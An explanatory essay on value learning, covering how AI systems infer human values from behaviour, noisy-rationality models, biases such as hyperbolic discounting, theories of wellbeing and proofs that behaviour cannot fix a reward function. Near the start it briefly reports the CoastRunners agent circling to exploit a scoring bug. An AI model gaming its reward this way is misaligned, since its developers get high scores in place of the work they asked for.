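# Which facts about human psychology a value-learning system should model

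## What a value-learning system must assume about people

In value learning, an AI system infers people's values from evidence, so programmers don't have to write them in by hand. The evidence can be what people do, such as the films they watch or the routes they drive, or what they say, such as which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Researchers turned to this approach partly because hand-written goals often go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an AI agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles.

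People forget things, put things off, hold false beliefs and misjudge risks, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want or what is good for them. To infer values from evidence, a value-learning system therefore needs a human model, meaning an assumption about how a person's values lead to their behaviour. Some human models contain a lot of psychology and others contain almost none. Two systems with the same evidence but different human models can reach opposite conclusions about the same person.

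### A smoker who wants to quit

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimates that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. About 68% of them wanted to quit and 53% had tried in the past year, but only about 9% had recently quit.

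Suppose a system knows only that a person smokes every day. If it assumes that the person weighs the pleasure of each cigarette against all its later costs and acts on the result, daily smoking is good evidence that cigarettes are worth it to them, and a helpful assistant would order more before they ran out. But the same behavior could also come from someone who gives far too much weight to the present and would be better off, by their own standards, as a non-smoker. If the system assumes this instead, a helpful assistant would look for ways to help them stop.

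Economists have argued over this case with real data. In 1988 Becker and Murphy proposed a model of "rational addiction", in which addicts know that smoking today will make them crave more tomorrow but smoke anyway because the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Such smokers should cut down as soon as they hear of a future price rise, since smoking less now makes it easier to smoke less later. Gruber and Köszegi tested this prediction in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), using birth records, which include how much the mother smokes, to measure smoking between the passage of a state cigarette tax increase in the US and the date it took effect. Smoking fell during that period, so smokers do look ahead.

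Gruber and Köszegi then built a second model with the same pleasures and cravings, except that the smoker discounts everything after the present by an extra factor. This model also predicts that smokers cut down before a tax rise. To tell the two models apart, they would have had to compare reactions to price rises at different distances in the future, and the data were too imprecise for that. But the models imply very different cigarette taxes. If smokers are rational addicts, the tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they overweight the present, it should also cover the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at around $30 a pack, about 100 times the estimated harm to others. In their simulations, the best tax could be at least a dollar a pack higher.

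Other evidence favours the second model. Gruber and Köszegi report that among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* (Chaloupka, Levy and White, 2019) reports a field experiment in which smokers overestimated their chances of future abstinence by more than 100%. A defender of rational addiction can reply that people try to quit to find out how hard it is, or on the chance that quitting will be easy that week. Gruber and Köszegi grant this is possible, but the average smoker tries to quit every eight and a half months, and they find it implausible that anyone learns so slowly.

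Even if that settles how smokers behave, it leaves open which of their preferences should count. Chaloupka and colleagues estimate that smokers' choices cost them $400 a week in wellbeing, judged by their own long-run preferences. Using those preferences as the standard, and treating the craving as a mistake, is a value judgment. Gruber and Köszegi make the same judgment openly, because these are the preferences a smoker would use when voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow. They also point out that, in their model, a small tax makes smokers better off by the preferences they hold at every moment of their lives, including when they crave a cigarette. The choice of standard therefore affects how large the tax should be, but not whether some tax is justified.

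### Reward functions, planners and policies

In value-learning research, a reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. It formally represents the person's values but leaves open which theory of wellbeing (how well a person's life goes for that person) should determine the numbers. A policy specifies what the person would do in each situation. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, and it includes all of the person's intelligence and biases.

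Armstrong and Mindermann write this as p(R) = π, where R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy. Reward inference means working backwards from a person's choices or judgements to R. It is usually called inverse reinforcement learning when the evidence is behaviour. Reward inference is difficult because the system sees only parts of π and must infer both p and R, which is like trying to recover two numbers from their product. Both accounts of the smoker fit the observed smoking. In the first, R ranks smoking above quitting and p makes no mistakes. In the second, R ranks quitting higher and p overweights the present.

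More observation helps less than one might think, because a model can predict a person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values, as Evans and colleagues note about their smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of a person's policy does not determine the reward function. To narrow the possibilities, a value-learning system also needs a normative assumption, which is a premise about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply this premise. Two examples are "long-run preferences are the real ones" and "people mostly do what is best for them".

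### Noisy rationality

The most common human model is a version of that last premise. It goes by the name of noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, and it holds that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. In symbols:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each option is its exp(β × value) divided by the sum of exp(β × value) over all options. The rationality parameter β determines how reliably the person picks the better option.

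Suppose a person chooses between option A, with value 1, and option B, with value 0, and β is 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, the person chooses A with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%, and B about 27% of the time. Only the gap between the values matters, so values of 11 and 10 would give the same result. If β is 0, both options get exp(0) = 1 and the person chooses each half the time, whatever the values are. If β is 5, the person chooses A more than 99% of the time, and the probability of choosing B approaches zero as β grows.

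Reward inference applies Bayes' rule to the formula to infer rewards from choices. Suppose a system considers two hypotheses about the smoker equally likely: a day with cigarettes is worth one unit more than a day without, or one unit less. With β at 1, a day of smoking has a probability of 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so each such day multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 2.72. After ten days of smoking in a row, the system puts the odds that the person is better off smoking at about 22,000 to 1, without taking the person's wish to quit into account.

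The noisy-rationality model is popular for decent reasons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that its one formula can handle very different kinds of evidence. When a person switches a robot off, for example, the robot can treat this as a choice between "off" and "let it carry on", and infer that what it was about to do had a low value. If a system assumed perfect rationality, a single mistake by the person would permanently rule out the true reward function, whereas under noisy rationality it only makes that function somewhat less likely. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the description that assumes the least about a person beyond their settling, on average, for an option close to the best one.

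The formula is also widely used in practice. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. It underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot or other model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. In RLHF, the formula gives the probability that a person comparing two answers prefers the one with the higher reward.

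Pitis also points out two weaknesses. First, choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. If someone picks A 73% of the time, the gap in value could be 1 with β at 1, or 10 with β at 0.1. A statement about how rational a person is therefore means nothing without fixed units of value. Second, the formula handles similar options badly. If there are eleven equally good answers and ten are paraphrases of each other, the formula predicts that people will choose one of the paraphrases 91% of the time and the different answer 9% of the time, though there are really only two options.

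### Random error and systematic bias

A bigger worry is that a fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as uniform random noise, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Many human errors are systematic biases, which go in a predictable direction.

Suppose a day without cigarettes is worth one unit more to a smoker than a day with them. If the smoker's errors are random and β is 1, the smoker abstains on 73% of days, and a system that watches for long enough will rank the two options correctly. Now suppose craving adds two units to the cigarette's apparent value at the moment of choice but no lasting value. The smoker then smokes on 73% of days, and a system that assumes random error will infer that smoking is worth one unit more, the reverse of the truth. More evidence will make the system more confident in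 this wrong answer, because a systematic bias doesn't tend to cancel out the way random errors do.

Hyperbolic discounting is a well-studied bias of this kind. It means valuing rewards much less after a short delay but only slightly less after each further delay. Evans and colleagues use a simple version in which a reward that arrives after a delay of d days keeps a fraction 1/(1 + d) of its value, and they illustrate it with two offers of money:

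| Offer | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| $100 now | 100 / 1 | 100 |
| $110 tomorrow | 110 / 2 | 55 |
| $100 in 30 days | 100 / 31 | 3.23 |
| $110 in 31 days | 110 / 32 | 3.44 |

A person might choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Both choices offer ten dollars more for waiting one extra day. After 30 days, the second choice has become the same as the first, and the person switches to taking the $100.

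The discount in this example is much too steep to be realistic, but the reversal doesn't depend on that. With the more general form 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the steepness, the person takes the immediate $100 whenever k is above 0.1, and prefers the later $110 in the distant pair for any k. Exponential discounting, the usual alternative, cannot produce the reversal because it multiplies value by the same factor for every day of delay. An extra 30 days therefore shrinks both offers by the same proportion and doesn't change which one the person prefers. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) cites a long line of behavioural research in which the hyperbolic form fits people better, and criticises work on reward inference for using only the exponential one. That is a little too strong, given Evans and colleagues' work nine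 years earlier, but it seems a fair description of what the field usually does.

A smoker who plans to quit next Monday can show the same reversal, preferring health to cigarettes in advance but not on Monday morning. Two smokers with the same reward function and discount curve can still behave differently, depending on whether they foresee this change. A "naive" smoker expects to keep to the plan and fails, while a "sophisticated" smoker anticipates the failure and may avoid places where people smoke.

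Evans and colleagues also consider people with false beliefs, such as someone who sets off for a restaurant not knowing it has closed. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer's early choices are poor evidence of their tastes. These errors fade with experience, so a model of people that uses one fixed error rate will be wrong about such a person at some stage.

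### How much psychology to include

A designer has roughly five options, from the least psychology to the most.

The leanest model represents only what affects wellbeing. For a smoker, that would include pleasure, health, money and regret, but not the quirks in how the smoker makes decisions. The argument for this model is that a system meant to serve people needs only facts that affect how well their lives go, and that a smaller model has fewer parts to get wrong. But a quirk that is unimportant in itself can still be necessary for interpreting the evidence. A system that learns from cigarette purchases, for example, needs a theory of craving to avoid inferring that the smoker is happy with them. How lean the model can be probably depends on whether the system learns from behaviour or from something more direct.

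Assuming random error is the second option. Its appeal is economy: one formula with one adjustable number covers almost any kind of evidence.

Third, the designer can add a few specific biases to the planner. Psychologists have documented many, and each can be added as a small, explicit change. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) changes one part of the standard calculation of long-run value at a time. Optimism changes the probabilities, loss aversion changes the rewards, and short-sightedness changes the discounting.

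The fourth option is to learn the biases from data, so the designer doesn't have to list them in advance. This is appealing because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people show a mixture of biases, some of which researchers have yet to discover. The approach still requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one attempt that relied on the assumptions that people are close to noisily rational and that the system can first learn the planner from labelled examples.

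Finally, the designer can fit a detailed model of human cognition that includes limits on memory, attention and computing power. Modeling those limits might explain many biases at once, including some that nobody thought to specify. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of this sort. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful. They accept that many biases might turn out to be sensible uses of limited thinking in the environments where humans evolved, but they expect this to be extremely difficult to work out in practice. They add that this approach would treat evolution's goals as if they were ours.

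Designers can also mix these options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches a model in which a person acts out of habit with some probability and is otherwise noisily rational. A system using this model could treat the cigarette the smoker always has after morning coffee as habit and infer little from it about the smoker's values. It would learn more from the smoker's decision to walk to the shop in the rain for another pack.

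## Arguments over which human tendencies count as mistakes

The simplest human model represents only what affects wellbeing, so a designer who chooses it must first decide what wellbeing is. Psychology alone can't settle this. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates the technical question of how to put values into an AI system from the normative question of which values to put in, and a theory of wellbeing is an answer to the normative question.

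### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. On pleasure-based theories, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. On desire-based theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and the usual candidates include health, knowledge, friendship and freedom.

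Suppose a woman believes that her colleagues respect her, but they laugh at her behind her back. She never finds out, and they treat her just as they would if they respected her. On a pleasure-based theory, her life is no worse for it. On a desire-based theory it is worse, because she wants their respect and doesn't have it. It is also worse on any objective list that includes real respect, and it would be worse even if she didn't care what they thought.

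A system would need different facts about her in each case. If pleasure is what matters, it needs facts about what lifts and lowers her mood, how long each effect lasts and how quickly she gets used to things. It also needs a rule for whether to count how she feels at the time or how she remembers it. It can ignore most of her false beliefs, unless she is likely to discover the truth. If desires are what matter, it has to distinguish what she wants for its own sake from what she wants only as a means, and it has to include wants about things she will never experience. Her false beliefs matter in this case, since she may think she has something that she lacks. A system with an objective list needs more facts about her circumstances and fewer about her mind, though it still needs some psychology to tell a friend from an acquaintance.

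"Model only what matters to wellbeing" therefore describes at least three different models. A designer who can't choose between them could start with what they have in common, such as counting chronic pain and loneliness as bad for nearly everyone. That would be close to what Gabriel calls a minimalist conception of alignment, which ties a system to some plausible scheme of human value and steers it away from unsafe outcomes. But this approach doesn't help much with the smoker, who enjoys cigarettes, wants to quit and would be healthier without them.

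### True preferences

Much of the work in economics and AI assumes something like a desire-based theory. An obvious problem is that people want some things only because they have made a mistake. For example, someone may want to go to a restaurant only because they don't know it is closed. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi proposed counting only a person's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for making rational choices. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommends "ideal preference" theories, which include Harsanyi's, as a promising basis for machine ethics.

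True preferences, meaning what people would want after careful and informed thought, are attractive because they let a system correct people by their own standards. But defining wellbeing as the satisfaction of true preferences requires more psychology than any other account. To work out a smoker's true preferences, a system has to model what the smoker believes now, where their reasoning goes wrong and which moods distort their choices, and then predict what they would want if they were well informed and free of those errors and moods. A designer who picks the simplest human model and then adopts this definition will have to model all the biases that the simple model left out.

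True preferences can also differ from wellbeing. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who argues that wellbeing does not consist in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. People sometimes knowingly act against their own interests. For example, a parent might give up a career to care for a sick child. Hausman thinks preferences are usually good evidence of what is good for people, because most people have their own wellbeing in mind when they choose. A system that learns what people want will therefore often learn what is good for them too, but it can't assume the two are the same.

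### Setting aside suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences. They describe each choice by a set of options and some "ancillary conditions". These are features of the setting that may sway the person but that an outside planner considers irrelevant to what is good for them, such as the order of the dishes on a cafeteria counter. Option x ranks above option y, written xP\*y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions. They show that weak assumptions rule out circular rankings, which would make it impossible to pick out a best option.

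Infante and colleagues describe an experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and then said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

A student with both valuations would take $8 over the mug and the mug over $2 whether she was choosing or selling, so $8 ranks above the mug and the mug ranks above $2. At $5, she would take the money if she were choosing but keep the mug if she were selling, so neither ranks above the other.

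To reduce the number of such gaps, Bernheim and Rangel suggest deleting "suspect" choices, meaning those made under conditions that impair a person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a course of action they want. A value-learning system built on this idea would need less psychology than one that models the whole planner, because it would have to recognise the conditions in which choices go wrong but wouldn't need a theory of how they do. Bernheim (2009), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, adds that this approach avoids possibly unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives.

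It is hard to decide which choices are suspect. In the mug experiment, nothing suggests that either the sellers or the choosers were confused. Or suppose a smoker throws away a pack on Sunday evening, then has a craving on Monday morning and buys another. If the system deletes Monday's choice, it ranks quitting above smoking. But the craving prevents the smoker from doing what they want only if they want to quit. For a rational addict, a craving is just a good reason to smoke. To apply the rule for deleting choices, the system would therefore already need to know what the smoker wants, which is what the rule was supposed to help it determine.

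The rule works when there is an independent ranking of the options. Some households buy their energy on a complicated tariff and pay more than they would elsewhere for the same product. Infante and colleagues call this a mistake because everyone would rather pay less, but they see no comparable ranking of mugs and money.

### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without the errors. Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call this "preference purification". One of their examples, from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, closely resembles value learning. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits a model that includes loss aversion (giving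 losses more weight than equal gains) and a distorted weighting of probabilities, resets both to neutral values, and uses the corrected model to choose. In reward-inference terms, the doctor infers a planner and a reward function together, then discards the planner's biases and keeps the reward function.

Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, but biases stop it from acting on them. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent. As Kahneman pointed out, rational choice needs a psychological explanation as much as irrational choice does.

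Infante and colleagues illustrate this with a man called Joe, who picks either cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. They think the cake's position could still affect SuperReasoner's choice. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would do for his health, but those facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination towards whatever is at the front. In that case, a system could remove all of Joe's errors and still not find a stable preference between cake and fruit.

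Infante and colleagues say something similar about risk. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, forbids this combination, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from each option. People seem to give more weight to the step from 99% to certainty than to the step from 10% to 11%.

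A purifier would treat this as a misjudgment of probability and correct it. But the people answering these questions have been told the probabilities and presumably believe them, even though they choose as if they didn't. A human model with distorted probabilities might therefore predict people's choices very well without giving the designer any reason to call the distortion a mistake.

One reply draws on Hausman's view that preferences are judgments people make for reasons, and so can be wrong. Inattention, overconfidence and addiction are good grounds for distrusting some of them. Hausman also accepts that sound reasoning won't always rank every pair of options. Infante and colleagues treat this as a gap in his case, but it could equally support a more modest kind of purification, in which a system corrects what better reasoning would change and leaves the rest open.

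Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies more directly. "Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for an imaginary, perfectly rational person. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which is roughly about reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is about having attitudes that fit together. If purified preferences are a more coherent version of the attitudes a person already has, we don't need to assume that the person has a flawless reasoner inside them.

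This seems a good answer to the psychological objection, but it doesn't settle the mug's price. Coherence requires the student to value the mug the same way in both settings, and any price from $3.12 to $7.12 would meet that requirement. Infante and colleagues don't object if analysts make people's choices consistent for practical purposes, provided they don't claim to have discovered what people really wanted. A value-learning system could follow this advice by keeping the whole range of prices and asking the student before it sells her mug for $5.

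### Four tendencies and what they change

The dispute is easier to handle one tendency at a time. A tendency belongs in the reward function if it changes what is good for a person and in the planner if it changes how their behaviour reflects what is good for them, and some tendencies belong in both.

| Tendency | Does it change what is good for the person? | Does it change how behaviour reflects it? |
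|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Yes, if the loss really hurts | Yes, if the person overestimates the hurt |
| Temptation | A little: giving in can be enjoyable | Yes, often a lot |
| Adaptation to hardship | Yes if pleasure or desire is what counts; no on most objective lists | Yes: people stop asking for what they lack |
| Concern for identity | Yes if desire is what counts; otherwise it depends | Yes: people turn down help that looks useful |

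Loss aversion can be a preference or a mistake. In the mug experiment, sellers wanted about $7 for a mug that buyers valued at about $3. If the sellers wanted more because parting with the mug would bother them, the mug was worth more to them once they owned it. A system that "corrected" this would keep swapping people's belongings for slightly better ones and leave them upset. If the sellers would have forgotten the mug within an hour, the extra $4 came from a bad forecast, and the system should model it as a planning error rather than as part of what they value. The choices look identical in both cases, so the system also needs to know how people feel after they lose things.

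**Temptation.** Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger at the time of choosing affects only behaviour, since it doesn't make a Mars bar taste better a week later. If the worker is hungry when the bar arrives, it does taste better, and on most theories that matters.

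Temptation can make people choose less of what tempts them. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a game in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the two on the other tray, although they understand the rule. A system that learned from their pointing alone would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

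**Adaptation to hardship.** The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people's preferences adjust to what is available to them. A woman who has never been allowed to study may stop wanting to. If she is now content, then on a pleasure-based theory she is better off than when she was frustrated, and she also has one fewer unmet desire. But on an objective-list theory that includes knowledge, she still lacks the knowledge she lacked before.

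Harsanyi's test may not help here, because she might know all the facts and reason perfectly well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the general point that adapted preferences are no more informed or rational than the ones they replaced, so we can't use those criteria to choose between them. The practical danger is that a system that takes adapted preferences at face value will do the least for people who have learned not to ask for much.

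**Concern for identity.** Someone who wants to have run a marathon doesn't get what they want by being driven to the finish line. Their goal is partly about themselves, and a system that represents only outcomes such as "at the finish" or "has a medal" will leave that part out. But concern for identity can also keep people from seeing what is good for them. Some people turn down hearing aids because they don't see themselves as old, and many of them are glad of the aids once they start wearing them.

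### Which psychological facts to represent

Sotala proposes that a value-learning system should model the feelings people attach to concepts. In this account, the brain learns which situations tend to lead to reward, groups similar situations under a concept, and attaches a good or bad feeling to that concept. Sotala defines a person's values as these emotionally charged concepts. The system would first learn what the person finds rewarding, which could include food, emotional reactions, moral intuitions and perhaps needs such as competence and autonomy. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. It would also judge its own actions by that map, so it wouldn't rewrite people's brains to make them easier to please unless that was acceptable under their values.

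Looking behind preferences helps with new situations. Sotala's example is American property law, which once gave landowners everything above their land "to an indefinite extent". After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. A bare list of landowners' preferences would not have shown that they could give up the sky without losing much they cared about.

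Feelings are an unreliable guide to values, though. "Wanting" and "liking" involve different processes in the brain, and Sotala focuses on liking because it seems closer to what people care about, while calling this a preliminary conjecture. Sotala also admits that the framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. Feelings can also spread from one situation to related ones. Someone with a fear of snakes may refuse a trip to the zoo, and later dread any occasion on which a friend might suggest one. Sotala takes this as a sign that feelings work like learned values, but a system that read these feelings as values would help the person avoid zoos for life.

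Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a reward function, has since set out a research agenda based on "partial preferences". A person has a partial preference when they imagine two situations that differ in one respect and prefer one of them, as when someone wishes they were rich rather than poor. The system would elicit these with short hypothetical questions, since long ones might create new preferences. It would then generalise these preferences and add them up, weighted by strength, into a single utility function, which serves as the reward function.

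In this scheme, people partly separate their own values from their mistakes through meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Wanting to be more generous, for example, gives generous preferences more weight. The system also removes false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it will make him happy and respected, the system keeps his wishes for happiness and respect but steers him elsewhere. The system does not remove cruel or bigoted values. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as a person's values is a normative assumption, and that people are quite likely to disagree when a machine tells them what they "really" prefer.

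*Beyond Preferences* has separate proposals for errors and for values. It recommends treating biases as sensible uses of limited thinking, an approach called "resource rationality". For instance, people act out of habit because planning takes effort. A system that assumed this would give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. Infante and colleagues might reply that this approach still assumes a rational agent, only one with less capacity to think. But resource rationality at least predicts which errors people will make, so psychologists can test it.

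*Beyond Preferences* describes how values guide decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by concepts such as health, honesty or beauty. They then weigh these evaluations against each other as far as they can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they decide.

All three proposals would probably favor a smoker's wish to quit over the craving to smoke. Sotala's system would find bad feelings attached to the idea of being a smoker. Armstrong's would find a meta-preference that gives the craving less weight. Under resource rationality, a considered decision to quit is better evidence of what the smoker values than a cigarette lit out of habit.

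They disagree more about a case from *Beyond Preferences*, in which a person must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Armstrong's method adds up the weights to produce an answer. He wants a single utility function partly because he expects it to stay stable when an AI system modifies itself. Sotala's system would predict how the person would resolve the conflict after considering each side in turn, though Sotala expects that the order could affect the result. *Beyond Preferences* allows that neither option may be better. In that case, a good assistant would help the person understand the choice and leave it to them.

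*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives some support to the more ambitious methods. It argues that human values have a rational structure, so a system can infer some of them from others without observing each one in behaviour. The system could then learn a good deal about how the emigrant would feel in the new country, though not necessarily how to weigh freedom against security.

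*Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (2017), a post by the pseudonymous writer orthonormal, describes an agent containing three subagents, each with its own ranking of outcomes. The agent takes an action if at least two subagents prefer it to the alternatives, and otherwise picks at random. If the rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no utility function can reproduce those choices. The post suggests as a minimum standard for value learning that if all three subagents prefer X to Y, the system shouldn't bring about Y when it could bring about X. This is much like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, with subagents in place of settings, and it likewise gives no guidance when the subagents disagree.

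The proposals also differ over what the system is for. Sotala and Armstrong want it to learn what a person values and use that to judge outcomes. *Beyond Preferences* argues that a general-purpose assistant should instead use its model of the user to meet standards for good assistance, which the people affected should agree on. This difference affects how much psychology the system needs to model. A system that makes hard choices for the user needs an accurate model of how they would weigh freedom against security, but one that leaves those choices to the user does not.

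## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of a person's policy does not determine their reward function. A system with this knowledge can already predict what the person would do in any situation, so further observation would add no information. The only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

### Three explanations for choosing cake

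Suppose Maria always picks cake over fruit. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria likes cake | 1 | 0 | Greedy: picks the option with the highest reward |
| Maria dislikes cake | −1 | 0 | Anti-rational: picks the option with the lowest reward |
| Maria doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Indifferent: picks cake whatever the rewards are |

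All three predict that Maria will pick cake every time. But an assistant that accepted the first would serve her cake, one that accepted the second would serve her fruit, and one that accepted the third might serve whatever was cheapest.

The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. This planner is not a believable account of a person, but no observation of the person's behaviour can rule it out.

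Researchers already knew of two milder problems. First, multiplying all rewards by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Second, behaviour in one setting can fit several reward functions. Maria might like cake because it is sweet or because it is rich, and offering her sorbet would help to tell which. New settings don't help when the planner is unknown, because the complete policy already covers every setting.

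Armstrong and Mindermann also measure the harm this ignorance could do as regret, which is how far an assistant falls short of the best it could have done for the person. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function.

Suppose Maria's dessert can be cake or fruit. One is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it always serves cake and she prefers fruit, its regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever she prefers. No strategy can guarantee less, because the assistant's regrets under a reward function and its exact opposite always add up to the gap between the best and worst outcomes, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more.

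### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Scientists usually apply this preference when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, and a planner that always picks the worst option seems needlessly strange. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

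Any explanation of Maria's behaviour must produce her policy when its planner is applied to its reward function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. All three explanations in the table are easy to build from the policy, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. For the first, the program only has to add "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else" and "pick the highest". If the shortest program for Maria's whole policy had a million characters, each of these explanations might need a hundred more.

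A realistic explanation has to produce the same policy and also specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A realistic planner would have to account for the size of this effect and for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. What people regard as irrational also varies between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions. An explanation that people would accept therefore contains information about whoever is judging it, as well as about Maria.

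This part of the argument is only a conjecture, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. We can reverse the sign of every reward in any explanation and have the planner reverse the signs back before it acts. The behaviour stays the same and the program is only a few characters longer. So even if a system found the realistic explanation, it would have almost no reason, on grounds of simplicity, to prefer it to one in which Maria hates everything she seems to want.

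The length of a program also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is written "0", making it the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can do basic things such as finding the largest number in a list or reversing a sign. They admit that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. This leaves a gap in their argument, but I don't expect it to help much in finding the realistic explanation, because anyone designing a language to make that explanation short would already need to know it.

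Other definitions of simplicity don't help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three explanations in the table, but a system could still use the indifferent planner for some situations and the greedy one for the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as a case of David Hume's point that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be, and they conclude that a system needs normative assumptions. They find it encouraging that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being foolish, and often agree. Since the proof applies to people as much as to machines, people must share some assumptions they didn't get from watching behaviour. A few of these might be enough for a value-learning system to infer the rest.

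### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, reaches a similar conclusion without a proof. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table listing what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

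Christiano's argument depends on what the inferred values are for. If an AI system only has to match a human expert, it can copy the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert's behaviour is always better. But a perfect copy of a doctor will repeat the doctor's misdiagnoses. To do better than the doctor, the system has to know which parts of the doctor's behaviour to discard, and it can only learn this from a model of the doctor's mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Making the model's predictions more accurate, which is the usual way to improve it, doesn't help here because it doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

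Christiano also doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than describing their behaviour in full. If researchers looked for what the human brain is really optimising, they would most likely find something like reproductive success, which isn't what most people want from an assistant. Cognitive scientists might even find that the question has no definite answer. This is close to the previous section's objection that there may be no rational agent inside us with complete and consistent preferences.

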